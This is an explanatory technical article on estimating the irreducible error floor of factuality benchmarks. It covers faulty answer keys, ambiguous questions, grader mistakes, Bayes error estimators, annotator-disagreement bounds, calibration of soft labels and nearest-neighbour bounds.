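# Estimating the irreducible error floor when evaluating model factuality

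## What an error floor is and what a wrong mark can mean

A factuality benchmark is a set of questions with reference answers that developers use to measure how often a language model gets facts right. The result is usually a single error rate. Part of that rate comes from the model's mistakes, and part comes from problems with the test, such as wrong reference answers, questions on which informed people disagree, and grading software that marks good responses wrong. The error floor is the share of measured error on a given test that would remain even if the model knew everything. The rest is correctable error.

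The error floor affects how scores should be interpreted. Suppose a model has a 12% error rate on a test whose floor is 9%, and its successor has a 10.5% error rate. The successor has halved the correctable error, from 3% to 1.5%, although the total error rate fell by only 1.5 percentage points.

Consider an invented test question, "In what year did the Harrow Lane Theatre open?" The model's answer is 1931, and the evaluation log contains only the word "incorrect". That mark could have at least five different causes.

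- The model erred. The theatre opened in 1928, and the answer key (the list of reference answers) has 1928.
- The key is wrong. The theatre did open in 1931, and whoever wrote the key typed 1913.
- The question is ambiguous. The first play ran in December 1931 and the mayor cut the ribbon in January 1932. The key has 1932, and a local historian could defend either year.
- The grader misread the response. The grader is the program, usually another language model, that decides whether a response matches the key. Here the key also has 1931, but the response went on to mention a refit in 1954, and the grader took 1954 for the answer.
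- The model never had the information. The true date survives only in a ledger in the town archive, no training text contains it, and the test offered nothing to look it up in. The year 1931 was a guess.

Researchers who audit benchmarks classify errors in similar but not identical ways. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) list ambiguous wording, incorrect keys and improper grading. They note that grading faults take the most work to find, because a reviewer has to read the model's outputs as well as the question and its key. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) group ambiguous questions and wrong keys as "benchmark errors" and keep grader errors separate. In one grader error, an automatic scorer gave zero to the answer P/(3√6) because the key had the equivalent √6P/18. Neither scheme has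 a separate category for missing information. That is reasonable for physics problems, which should contain what the solver needs, but much less reasonable for factual questions such as when a theatre opened.

Deciding which cause explains a wrong mark takes judgement. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) concerns models that check whether evidence supports a claim. After an automatic first pass for suspicious items, five of its authors reviewed the remaining items by hand. They agreed on 52.4% of the examples and treated the others as potentially ambiguous. Sometimes the cause depends only on how the question is worded. *GT-FENG* (2026) gives the example of 41%, which is wrong for the state and year in the question but is Iowa's current standard and was Oklahoma's in 2018. Answering 41% is a model error if the question states the state and year, but a defensible answer to an ambiguous item if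 it doesn't.

A wrong mark can also have more than one cause. If a model is wrong about the theatre and the answer key is wrong too, the model's answer is still marked wrong after the key is corrected.

### Bayes error

Statistics has an older concept for the lowest reachable error rate, the Bayes error. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, define it as the infimum of the expected classification error over all measurable functions. This means that no predictor can do better on average, given the information it receives and how the labels are produced.

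The formula follows in a few steps. Let x stand for everything the predictor receives about an item, and y for the label that will count as right. Given x, each possible label has some probability p(y | x). A predictor that must commit to one answer is right with the probability of that answer, so it does best by choosing the most probable one. What remains is the chance that the most probable answer fails:

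Bayes error = average over items of [1 − max p(y | x)]

If there are only two labels, such as "true" and "false", and η is the probability of "true", the best guess is wrong with probability min(η, 1 − η).

| Claim | η | Best answer | Chance that it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | true | 0 |
| B | 0.9 | true | 0.1 |
| C | 0.6 | true | 0.4 |
| D | 0.5 | either | 0.5 |
| Average | | | 0.25 |

The Bayes error is 0.25. Three of the four claims carry some doubt, and each adds only the chance that its best answer is marked wrong. C and D supply nine tenths of the total. The figure is an average over repeated labelling. Someone who answers "true" four times has a 27% chance (1 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5) of full marks on any one draw of the labels, so beating the floor on a tiny test means little. Beating it on a large test is worth investigating, because the model may have trained on the test.

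The min(η, 1 − η) shortcut works only for two labels. If an open question has three candidate answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the item adds 0.5, the combined probability of the two answers the predictor did not choose.

The theatre's opening date is fixed, so the probability applies to the label. The label depends on which annotator (a person or model that labels items) got the item, which source that annotator trusted, and what "open" meant to them. A soft label gives a probability for each possible label, often the share of annotators who chose it. If 18 of 20 annotators call claim B true, its soft label is 0.9. Ishida and colleagues point out that the Bayes error is zero when the classes separate completely. They expect it to be higher for medical images, because even medical technologists can disagree about the right label.

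Soft labels can come from annotators' stated confidence as well as from counted votes. Stated confidence is calibrated when it matches observed frequencies, so about 90% of the claims to which an annotator gives 0.9 should turn out true. *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that even perfectly calibrated soft labels can leave the formula's estimate far off. Suppose an annotator answers 0.5 for each of 100 settled claims, of which 50 are true and 50 false. The annotator is perfectly calibrated, but the formula returns a Bayes error of 50% when the real figure, measured against the truth, is zero.

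### Three choices that set the floor

The same question can have different error floors depending on what the model may consult, who or what supplies the labels, and how the grader scores responses.

The x in p(y | x) includes whatever the model may consult. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, built a set of 1,000 short questions, mostly about obscure facts, to test what models remember. The best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an F1 score of 55.6 without tools. (F1 here combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly.) With tools such as search, performance on the same questions became "near perfect". So most of the shortfall did not come from limits in the questions themselves. The result also suggests that wrong answer keys, ambiguity and grader errors together lowered scores only slightly on this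 set, since a model with search could hardly come close to full marks otherwise. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) similarly reports that a smaller model with search clearly beat a larger one without it on short factual questions.

Whether the shortfall without tools belongs to the floor depends on what counts as a better model. A model can be corrected on a forgotten or unseen fact if developers may add training text, but if that text is fixed, the model can't recover a fact missing from it. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, mostly avoid this problem in their test of model memory by keeping only questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia, which they assume is a significant part of every developer's training text. A miss is then more likely to come from failed recall than from missing training text. They test search on a different set of questions, so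 the difference between a model's memory and search scores is poor evidence of how much missing information lowers its score.

Next, the labels. Against the truth, a settled true-or-false claim has η of exactly 1 or 0 and a Bayes error of zero. Now let random slips affect 4 entries in every 100 of the key. Against that key, η is 0.96 or 0.04, and the floor is 4% for the very same facts. A model that knew everything would score 96%. To do better, a model would have to learn the slips, either from a leaked copy of the test or because the slips follow a pattern, such as a misconception that the key's writers shared. (An evaluator can book the 4% as Bayes error against the key, or as something the key adds to a Bayes error of zero against the truth, but shouldn't book it twice.)

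Labels can also describe a different task from the one the model faces. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object. People seem to have assigned its labels before the pictures were shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. For a later set of labels, CIFAR-10H, roughly 50 people per image judged the shrunken pictures. Ushio and colleagues show that the Bayes error computed from these later labels is higher than the test error of an existing image classifier. Except by luck, no model can have an error rate below the true floor, so the estimate is the floor for a harder task, naming objects in blurry thumbnails. Similarly, disagreement among people answering from memory does not give the floor for a model with a search engine.

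The floor also depends on how answers are scored. Claim D above adds 0.5 because the test allows only one label. If the key accepts either answer for D, D adds nothing and the floor of the four-claim test halves to 0.125. Scoring rules matter for numeric answers too. For a question about how many UN Volunteers served in 2019, the key gave 8,282 and a model answered 8,333. The answer failed under the original grading instruction, which required a match to the last significant figure. It passed after Haas and colleagues rewrote the key to accept anything from 8,199 to 8,365. Rewriting numeric keys in this way raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions. Some of that gain comes from the lower floor. Some may come from accepting answers that were slightly wrong, and the score can't separate the two. Whether to count an abstention, such as "I don't know", as an error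 is also a scoring choice.

Two numbers describe a grader's mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of true positives that the grader marks as positive, and specificity is the share of true negatives that it marks as negative. Swapping which class is called positive swaps the two figures, so a report must state its choice. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), exact matching, which accepts a response only if its wording equals the reference, rejected 48 of 115 correct answers and accepted none of 26 wrong ones. With "correct answer" as the positive class, sensitivity is 67/115, or 58%, and specificity is 100%. On answers like these, a model that was always right would show an error rate of about 42%, though partly wrong references caused some of the rejections. A looser rule, containment, rejected only 19 correct answers but accepted 2 wrong ones, for a sensitivity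 of 83% and a specificity of 92%.

### Irreducible and reducible uncertainty

Machine learning researchers have two terms for the split between the error floor and correctable error. Aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible and comes from randomness in the outcome, while epistemic uncertainty is reducible and comes from not knowing something. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, contrast a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may think both answers equally likely in each case, but they can resolve only the question about the word by looking it up.

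The split between reducible and irreducible uncertainty depends on what information is available. In an example from Hüllermeier and Waegeman, two classes overlap when the learner sees one measurement per item, and no predictor can separate them in the overlap. A second measurement separates them completely, so the uncertainty was irreducible only relative to the first.

Search does the same to a factual question. Suppose the model has only the words of the theatre question, and its training text never mentioned the place. Several years fit equally well and the model has no way to tell which is right, so the uncertainty is irreducible. If the model can search, and one query would find the archive's page, the same uncertainty is ignorance that a competent search can remove. But if the pages it finds give December 1931 for the first play and January 1932 for the ceremony, further searching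 won't help, because the word "open" is ambiguous. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, describe how uncertainty can change from irreducible to reducible and back. In their example, a user asks when the first Harry Potter film came out without naming a country. The ambiguity is irreducible for a model that must answer at once, but not for one that can ask a question back.

Papers even classify the same remedy differently. According to *JUCAL* (2026), more training examples reduce epistemic uncertainty, while more information about each item reduces aleatoric uncertainty. A retrieved web page is surely more information about the item, yet *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) lists retrieval among the ways to reduce epistemic uncertainty. The two positions are compatible, because retrieval reduces aleatoric uncertainty if the page counts as part of x and epistemic uncertainty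 if it counts as something the model might have known.

Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that in open conversation the choice of label is ultimately subjective. This is less of a problem for evaluators, because a written test fixes the tools, the number of turns and the scoring, which is usually enough to give "irreducible" a definite meaning. A free-running chat has no such rules, so it's doubtful that a single floor exists.

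### Blaming the model for the floor, and excusing it with the floor

Much of a measured error rate can come from faults in the benchmark or grader rather than the model, as the physics audit by Ansari and colleagues shows. On four of their six benchmarks, experts examined only questions on which the grader had rejected every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, 250 questions in all. They traced 143 of these failures to faulty questions or reference solutions, 95 to the grader and 12 to the model. These proportions don't carry over to wrong marks in general, because one would expect faulty questions to be more common among those a strong model never gets right. The experts also checked the question and key first and gave each case one label, so they attributed a failure to a flawed question even if the model had also made a mistake. Still, anyone relying on the raw scores would have badly misjudged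 the model's ability in physics.

Studies often make this assumption without stating it. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) is unusual in stating openly that it assumes its question sets are well curated and treats any remaining ambiguity and inconsistent labels as negligible. If the floor is 3%, this does little harm when models miss half the questions, but when they miss 5%, it wrongly attributes most of the error to the models. The problem can be greater where labels are matters of opinion. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) estimates that at least about 33% of the error on GoEmotions, a set of texts with emotion labels, is irreducible. One would hope for a smaller share on questions of fact.

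The opposite mistake is to dismiss the remaining errors as noise in the test. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) describe how scores on a benchmark stall at 90 or 95%, people declare it saturated and blame the remaining errors on bad labels, and the field moves on to something harder. They cleaned samples from fifteen such benchmarks and found that, for most of them, label noise did account for more than half of the model failures. But on most of the cleaned sets, no model they tested got everything right, and some failures were systematic. For example, when asked which of two events came second, several models named the first one more than 85% of the time. Dismissing the last 5% of errors as label noise would have hidden these failures. The models tested were those of January 2025, and newer ones may well no longer fail in these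 particular ways.

Subtracting a constant from every model's error doesn't correct either misreading, because a faulty test can inflate some models' errors more than others'. About 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, are invalid. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom on GSM8K before revision and second from the top afterward.

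## Estimating the floor from repeated human labels

When several people label the same item and disagree, no model can match all of them. Repeated labels are therefore the most direct evidence about the Bayes error, and using them takes a one-line calculation and no model training. However, most datasets have only a few labels per item, and the annotators may have done a different task from the one used to produce the answer key.

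### The direct estimator

Ishida and colleagues estimate the two-label Bayes error by averaging min(η, 1 − η) over the n items at hand:

estimated Bayes error = (1/n) × sum over items of min(η, 1 − η)

The formula needs only the soft labels, so a hospital could apply it to its doctors' stated confidence without releasing any patient records. If the soft labels are correct, the estimator is unbiased, and with probability at least 1 − δ it falls within √(ln(2/δ)/(8n)) of the Bayes error, where n is the number of items. For 1,000 items and 95% confidence, the bound is ±2.1 percentage points.

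*Demystifying the Optimal Performance of Multi-Class Classification* (Jeong, Cardone and Dytso, 2023) extends the estimator to any number of labels by averaging 1 − max p(y | x) instead. It also bounds the estimator's variance. With two labels, a 10% Bayes error and 1,000 items, the standard error is at most 0.6 percentage points, so the number of items is rarely the main problem.

The main problem is that nobody observes η. The usual substitute is the vote share, the fraction of m annotators who chose "true". For a claim with η = 0.8 and three annotators, all three agree with probability 0.52 (0.512 for "true" and 0.008 for "false"), in which case the claim adds nothing to the estimate. They split two to one with probability 0.48, in which case it adds 1/3. The expected contribution is therefore 0.48 × 1/3 = 0.16, below the correct value of 0.20.

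The loss occurs because the formula always counts the smaller group of votes. When two of the three annotators happen to pick the less likely label, two thirds of the votes are against the best answer, but the formula counts only one third. The same calculation for other claims gives these expected contributions:

| η | Correct contribution | 3 votes | 5 votes | 10 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.048 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
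| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.160 | 0.186 | 0.199 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.240 | 0.298 | 0.353 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.313 | 0.377 |

Three votes per claim are nearly enough when almost everyone agrees, but for an evenly split claim the estimate includes only half of its contribution to the floor. With one vote per claim, the estimate is always zero.

Ushio and colleagues prove that this bias is never upward. For one item, its size is at most the smaller of η(1 − η)/(m|2η − 1|) and √(π/2m). The first expression is smaller for items well away from an even split, where four times as many votes cut the bound to a quarter. The second is smaller near an even split, where the same increase only halves the bound.

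An evaluator who doesn't know η can't compute those bounds, so Ushio and colleagues derive another that needs only an upper limit on the Bayes error. They apply it to CIFAR-10, sorted into animals and vehicles, using 10,000 images with about 50 votes each from CIFAR-10H. The new bound limits the bias to 0.00276. The earlier bound by Ishida and colleagues allowed a bias of up to 0.557, which is uninformative because a two-label Bayes error can't exceed 0.5.

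That figure assumes a Bayes error of at most 0.05%, the test error of a Vision Transformer (a neural network for images) on the original labels. The votes come from a different labelling process, for which Jeong and colleagues estimate a Bayes error of about 0.5%. With a safer limit of 1%, the same formula gives a bound of about 0.014, which is much tighter than 0.557 but still larger than the Bayes error being estimated.

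Ishida and colleagues also show how to remove the bias. Their method needs someone who can say, without relying on the votes, which label is more likely for each item. The evaluator then uses the share of votes against that label, even when those votes are the majority. For the claim with η = 0.8, this makes the expected contribution exactly 0.20, however few annotators there are. On a factuality test, an expert with access to sources could identify the more likely label.

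### A bracket from pairwise disagreement

Two labels per item are enough to bound the Bayes error above and below. Let d be the share of items on which two independent annotators disagree, and let e = min(η, 1 − η) for a given item. The annotators disagree on that item when exactly one of them gives the likelier label, which has probability 2e(1 − e).

Since e is at most 1/2, the factor 2(1 − e) is at least 1, so the chance of disagreement is at least e. Averaged over items, this means that the Bayes error is at most d. For the other side, the curve 2e(1 − e) bends downward, so its average over items can't exceed its value at the average e. Writing B for the Bayes error, d ≤ 2B(1 − B). Solving for B gives the lower end:

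(1 − √(1 − 2d))/2 ≤ Bayes error ≤ d

With d = 18%, the square root is √0.64 = 0.8, and the Bayes error lies between 10% and 18%. (The nearest-neighbour bounds in the next section rest on the same inequality.)

The true floor depends on how the ambiguity is spread across items. It is 10% if every item is equally ambiguous, with nine annotators in ten favouring one label. It is 18% if annotators always agree on 64% of the items and are equally likely to choose either label on the other 36%. Distinguishing these patterns takes at least four votes per item. With three votes, 27% of items split two to one under both patterns, but with four, two-two ties occur on 4.9% of items under the first pattern and 13.5% under the second.

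With two or three votes per item, the direct estimator's expected value is exactly d/2, here 9%, which is below the bracket's lower limit for the Bayes error. A team with three votes per item is better off reporting the bracket.

For questions with many possible answers, the upper end of the bracket is still d, and the lower end becomes 1 − √(1 − d), or 9.4% in the example. Sampling error in d widens both versions of the bracket. If the 18% comes from 500 items, its 95% interval is about 14.6% to 21.4%, and the bracket widens to roughly 8% to 21%.

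The d in these formulas is raw disagreement, but many papers report only a chance-corrected coefficient, which can't be used in its place. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) surveys these coefficients. The best known, Cohen's kappa, is (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance)/(1 − agreement expected by chance). Suppose annotators agree on 82% of claims. If each calls half the claims true, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.64. If each calls 90% of them true, chance agreement is 82% and kappa is zero. The disagreement rate, and therefore the bracket, is the same in both cases. When a paper reports kappa and chance agreement, d is (1 − kappa) × (1 − chance agreement).

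### Why annotator agreement is not a ceiling on accuracy

In *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović (2016) tested the common belief that a model can't agree with annotators more often than they agree with each other. This was their main hypothesis, and they tested it on 1.6 million tweets in 13 languages. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Some results fit the hypothesis. The Polish classifier peaked at 0.536 when annotators agreed at 0.571, and the Slovenian one at 0.459 against 0.485. But the Bulgarian classifier reached 0.378 when annotators agreed at 0.367. They took this to mean that agreement below about 0.4 is a poor guide to a task's difficulty.

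The upper end of the bracket, B ≤ d, means that the best possible model agrees with a randomly chosen annotator (at a rate of 1 − B) at least as often as two annotators agree with each other (at a rate of 1 − d). If every claim has η = 0.9, two annotators agree 82% of the time, and a model that always gives the likelier label agrees with either of them 90% of the time. The model's rate is higher because either annotator may give the less likely label, which the model never does. The two rates are equal only if annotators are either unanimous or evenly split on every claim.

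Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, confirmed this by simulation. Two simulated annotators labelled items at random, with probabilities that depended on one number per item, and a simple statistical model was trained on 1,000 of their labels. On 100 new items, the model's average F1 score against the annotators was 0.67, compared with 0.58 between the annotators. Kappa was 0.35 for the model and 0.16 between the annotators.

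Richie and colleagues then varied the conditions, and the model exceeded annotator agreement in 46 of 54 combinations. Its advantage grew when the annotators had different thresholds for saying "yes", because the model learned a compromise closer to each of them than they were to one another. In all eight combinations where it lost, the annotators used information that the model lacked, and in seven of those the model's answers were also partly random. So a real model may well fall short of annotator agreement, but that agreement doesn't limit how well it can do. If a fact-checking model matches the key on 88% of claims and annotators agree on 82%, that gap alone is no reason to suspect leaked test data.

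### When annotators and answer key come from different tasks

The estimates above describe the answer key only if its labels come from the same process as the annotators' votes. CIFAR-10H violates this condition because its annotators voted on shrunken photographs. Jeong and colleagues estimate an error floor of 0.5% for telling animals from vehicles, which is ten times the Vision Transformer's test error. With all ten classes, their estimate is 4.56%, but the best model error they cite is 0.5%. On Fashion-MNIST-H, a similar collection of votes on small grey pictures of clothing, the estimate is 28% and the best model error is 3%.

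Ishida and colleagues had noticed the problem in their own CIFAR-10H results. They first suspected that the Vision Transformer had overfitted the test images, some of which duplicate training images. Its error rose slightly on a version of the test set without the duplicates, and much more on a newly collected test set, but it stayed below the estimated floor on both.

They then kept the original test images but drew a new "correct" label for each at random from its CIFAR-10H votes, and scored the model against these labels. The model's error rose to the estimated floor or slightly above it. For a two-way split of Fashion-MNIST-H, the same procedure gave a classifier error of 3.85% and an estimated floor of 3.48%. The floor estimated from the votes was therefore sensible for a model predicting labels drawn from those votes.

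An evaluator who has individual votes for a factuality test can run the same check by scoring the model against both the official key and a random annotator's label. If the model's error is below the estimated floor only with the official key, the annotators probably had a harder task than the people who wrote the key. For example, the annotators may have worked from memory while the key's writers consulted sources.

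### Calibrating soft labels

Some distortions are regular enough to correct. Annotators who state their confidence may be consistently underconfident, giving 0.7 to claims that are almost certainly true, which makes the direct estimate of the floor far too high. Ushio and colleagues propose recalibrating such labels before averaging them. Their method also needs a hard label for each item from the process whose floor is being estimated, such as the label in the answer key.

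They use isotonic calibration. It sorts the items by stated confidence, then replaces the confidences with the rising (or level) sequence of numbers that best fits the hard labels in squared error. Wherever the hard labels are out of order, the method pools neighbouring items and gives them their average. Here is an invented example with eight claims (1 means that the key has "true"):

| Stated confidence | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
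|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key's verdict | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Calibrated value | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The raw confidences give a floor of 39%, and the calibrated values give 12.5%. Eight claims are far too few for a reliable estimate. Swapping the third and fourth verdicts would have reduced the calibrated floor to zero.

With enough data, the method works if the stated confidences rank the items correctly by η, even if their values are wrong. The guaranteed upper bound on the error shrinks roughly in proportion to the inverse cube root of the number of items, so halving it takes about eight times as many items. If the confidences also contain random noise, they add an error that remains however many items are used.

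Calibration isn't enough to estimate the floor accurately, as shown by the earlier example of an annotator who answers 0.5 to every claim. Isotonic calibration can't repair these labels because it relies on the order of the confidences, and here they are all identical. Perfectly calibrated labels can overstate the floor but never understate it. They give the lowest error achievable by someone who sees only the stated confidence, and seeing the claim as well can't raise that lowest error.

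Rescaling that preserves the order of annotators' scores works only if the scores already rank claims correctly, which is hard to achieve for factual claims. People tend to be confident about familiar claims, including false ones. If annotators give 0.9 to a popular myth and 0.6 to an obscure truth, no order-preserving rescaling can correct both scores.

Ushio and colleagues found that the floor estimated from raw CIFAR-10H labels was far above the Vision Transformer's error, and that every calibration method they tried lowered the estimate to a more plausible level. But on Fashion-MNIST, a method that sorts confidences into 25 bins still gave a floor well above an existing classifier's error. To compare methods without knowing the true floor, the researchers added known amounts of label noise and checked whether each estimate rose as it should. Isotonic calibration and Platt scaling, which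 fits an S-shaped curve, were among the best on most datasets. Beta calibration, which fits a more flexible curve, did much worse on several.

Ratings need care because they aren't probabilities. Jeong and colleagues rescaled film ratings to run from 0 to 1 and obtained a Bayes error of about 0.31 for whether a viewer likes a film. If every viewer gave a film the middle rating, its soft label would be 0.5 and the formula would treat it as a toss-up, even though the viewers agreed completely. Fact-checking scales with "half true" in the middle can lead to the same mistake.

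### What three votes per item can support

In *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, published in August 2026, Keito Inoshita applies several of these ideas to a dataset with few votes and a lot of disagreement. GoEmotions has 57,828 texts with an average of 3.41 annotators each. Inoshita groups its 28 labels into either seven or four classes and asks how much of a trained classifier's error no model could remove. (The paper calls the floor a "ceiling" on predictability.)

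Inoshita first defines what counts as a right answer. Under the random-annotator protocol, it is the label of one annotator drawn at random. Under the majority-vote protocol, it is the label that most of the item's annotators chose. A third protocol compares the model's probabilities with the soft label, so no single answer counts as right.

The first two protocols can give very different floors. For a two-label item with η = 0.8, the random-annotator floor is 0.20. If the key is the majority vote of three annotators, it is "true" 89.6% of the time and the floor is 0.104. With five annotators, the floor is 0.058. Many benchmarks use a majority vote as their key, so comparing model error rates on them with a random-annotator floor makes the models look closer to the limit than they are. The GoEmotions results below all use the random-annotator protocol.

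Using the same votes to estimate the floor and to score predictions also distorts the comparison. If a predictor copies the majority of three votes and is scored against those same votes, its expected error on items with η = 0.8 is 0.16. It appears to beat the true floor of 0.20 only because its predictions come from the votes used to score it. Inoshita avoids this by dividing each item's annotators into two groups, one for estimating the floor and one for scoring the classifier. This leaves even fewer votes for estimating the floor, about 2.3 per item.

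The next step is to try to separate annotators' mistakes from real ambiguity. In the model, each annotator has a noise rate, which is the probability that their label has nothing to do with the text. Otherwise, the label is drawn from the text's distribution of emotions. Because annotators label many texts and most texts have several annotators, an iterative fitting procedure can estimate both the noise rates and the distributions.

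With so few votes, the procedure does not separate annotator mistakes from real ambiguity well. In a simulation with realistic numbers of annotators, it ranked annotators well but estimated the average noise rate at 0.375 when the true rate was 0.212. Because it overestimates noise, it removes real ambiguity along with the mistakes. In one such test, it estimated the floor at 0.216 when the true Bayes error was 0.373. Inoshita therefore treats the cleaned vote-share estimate only as a lower bound.

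Inoshita compares three estimators of the floor. Plain vote shares give an estimate that is too low, for the reason given earlier, and the NSB estimator (named after Nemenman, Shafee and Bialek) gives one that is too high in this setting. An empirical Bayes method falls between them. It estimates typical patterns of agreement from the whole dataset, then adjusts each text's vote shares, which are based on only a few votes, towards those patterns.

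With seven classes and before any noise removal, the estimated floor is 0.258 using vote shares and 0.391 using NSB. The classifier's error is 0.388, so the same data are compatible with a classifier that has plenty of room to improve and with one that has none. Inoshita divides the floor by the classifier's error and gets ratios from 0.38 to 1.03, depending on the estimator and the treatment of noise. A ratio above 1 would mean that the classifier had beaten the best possible predictor, so Inoshita treats it as a warning that the floor was overestimated or labels leaked.

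Inoshita decided in advance to assert a claim about how close the classifier is to the floor only if it held at the cautious end of both the range of estimators and the 95% confidence interval, with both seven and four classes, and after noise removal. The only claim that passed was that at least about 33% of the classifier's error on GoEmotions is irreducible. This figure comes from the lowest ratio across nine combinations of settings, 0.3375. It is approximate because the confidence interval at the default settings extends roughly 0.018 either side of the estimate, and a similar interval around 0.3375 would reach down to 0.32.

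A simulation with a known Bayes error of 0.261 supports this caution. Inoshita generated 100 datasets of 2,000 items each and computed a 95% confidence interval for each estimator on every dataset.

| Estimator | Average bias, 3 votes | Intervals containing the truth, 3 votes | Average bias, 5 votes | Intervals containing the truth, 5 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote shares | −0.072 | 0% | −0.044 | 0% |
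| Empirical Bayes | +0.001 | 75% | +0.003 | 89% |
| NSB | +0.064 | 0% | +0.040 | 0% |

The range between the vote-share and NSB estimates contained the true value in all 100 datasets. The intervals for vote shares never contained it, because resampling the items captures only the variation from which items are in the test, not the bias from having few votes. Empirical Bayes probably looks better here than it would on real votes, because the simulated data came from the same family of distributions that the method assumes.

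Isotonic calibration doesn't fix the problem of having few votes either. When Inoshita treated each of the 28 emotions as a separate yes-or-no question, plain vote shares and a simplified version of Ushio and colleagues' calibration method both gave an average floor of 0.0274. A correction for the number of votes raised the estimate to 0.0369.

The 33% is specific to GoEmotions and to one classifier. The same cautious calculation gave 41% for offensiveness, 36% for irony and 42% for another emotion dataset. But the classifiers in those tests had not been trained on those datasets, which raises their error and lowers the ratio. The only large language model Inoshita tested on GoEmotions was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. It did worse than the specialised classifiers, so we can infer little from these results about how close current models come to the floor.

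### From emotions to factual claims

Some of these points apply to factual claims as well as emotions. Three votes per claim understate the floor of a two-label test, a majority-vote key has a different floor from a randomly chosen annotator's label, and a range is safer than a single estimate.

Votes mean something different on factual questions than on subjective ones. An emotion dataset may need to record that 30% of readers find a text sad. But if 30% of annotators answering from memory say that Sydney is the capital of Australia, they are wrong. The direct estimator would add 0.30 to the floor for that question, although the correct contribution is zero when the answer key is copied from an atlas.

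Agreement between annotators can also make the floor look too low. As *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) points out, an evaluator can observe how often annotators agree with each other but not how often they agree with the truth. If every annotator believes the same myth and the key's writer believes it too, disagreement is zero and the bracket puts the floor at zero, but a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong. So on a factual test, disagreement between annotators gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the floor unless the annotators' labels and the key's come from the same process.

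Inoshita's noise model is also less suitable for facts because it assumes that mistakes are unrelated to the item, such as a slip of the mouse. With facts, many people often give the same wrong answer to the same question, and the model would count these shared mistakes as real ambiguity.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) shows that the interpretation of disagreement depends heavily on whether each item is assumed to have one true answer. Ambiguous items had more errors when the study compared each label with a shared consensus, but fewer when it compared each annotator's labels with that annotator's own later judgement. People disagreed with the group on these items but stood by their answers. Either interpretation may be reasonable for emotions, but when a claim has a definite answer, a label can be wrong even if the annotator stands by it.

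The methods fit best when annotators and model have the same evidence, as when judging whether a given passage supports a claim. Even then, someone needs to examine the disagreements. Suppose two annotators check 400 claims against their passages and disagree on 72 of them, or 18%. An adjudicator finds that one annotator misread the passage in 48 cases and that both answers are defensible in the other 24. Ambiguity then accounts for disagreement on 6% of the claims, which lowers the bracket for that part of the floor from 10% to 18% down to roughly 3% to 6%.

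The 48 misreadings still matter if single annotators produced the benchmark's key in the same way, because the key will contain similar errors. The adjudicator saw only the claims on which the two annotators disagreed, so finding a mistake they both made requires checking the key against the passages.

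## Bounding the floor from the data without repeated labels

Most benchmarks have only one label per item, so an evaluator can't count disagreements between annotators. Comparing similar items can partly make up for this. A classifier assigns each item one of a fixed set of labels based on its features, which are numbers that describe the item. If items with different labels have nearly the same features, no classifier can separate them using those features alone. The amount of overlap therefore bounds the lowest error that any classifier using those features could reach.

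For text, the features usually come from an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that a neural network computes so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists.

### Nearest neighbours

The nearest-neighbour classifier gives each new item the label of the closest item in a labelled collection. Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved in 1967 that, with unlimited data, this method's error gives upper and lower bounds on the Bayes error. In that limit, the closest item has practically the same features as the new one, so its label works like a second annotator's vote. The two labels therefore differ with probability 2η(1 − η), and the bounds from pairwise disagreement apply here too.

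Cherubin (2017), in *Bayes, not Naïve*, gives the version for any number of labels. If L is the number of labels and R is the nearest-neighbour error, then

((L − 1)/L) × (1 − √(1 − L × R/(L − 1))) ≤ Bayes error ≤ R

With R = 0.18, the lower end is 0.10 for two labels and 0.095 for ten.

### Counting links in a spanning tree

Berisha, Wisler and colleagues (2014), in *Empirically Estimable Classification Bounds Based on a Nonparametric Divergence Measure*, bound the two-label Bayes error with a measure of how far apart the classes are. Let p and q be the shares of the two classes, and f and g the densities of their features. Then

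D = ∫ (pf − qg)²/(pf + qg) dx

(1 − √D)/2 ≤ Bayes error ≤ (1 − D)/2

When the classes are equally common, D is the Henze–Penrose divergence. It is 1 if the classes never overlap and 0 if their features have identical distributions.

An evaluator can estimate D without estimating f or g. The evaluator first joins all N items into a minimum spanning tree, the network that connects every item with the shortest total length of links, and then counts the links between items with different labels. If there are C such links, D is approximately 1 − 2C/N.

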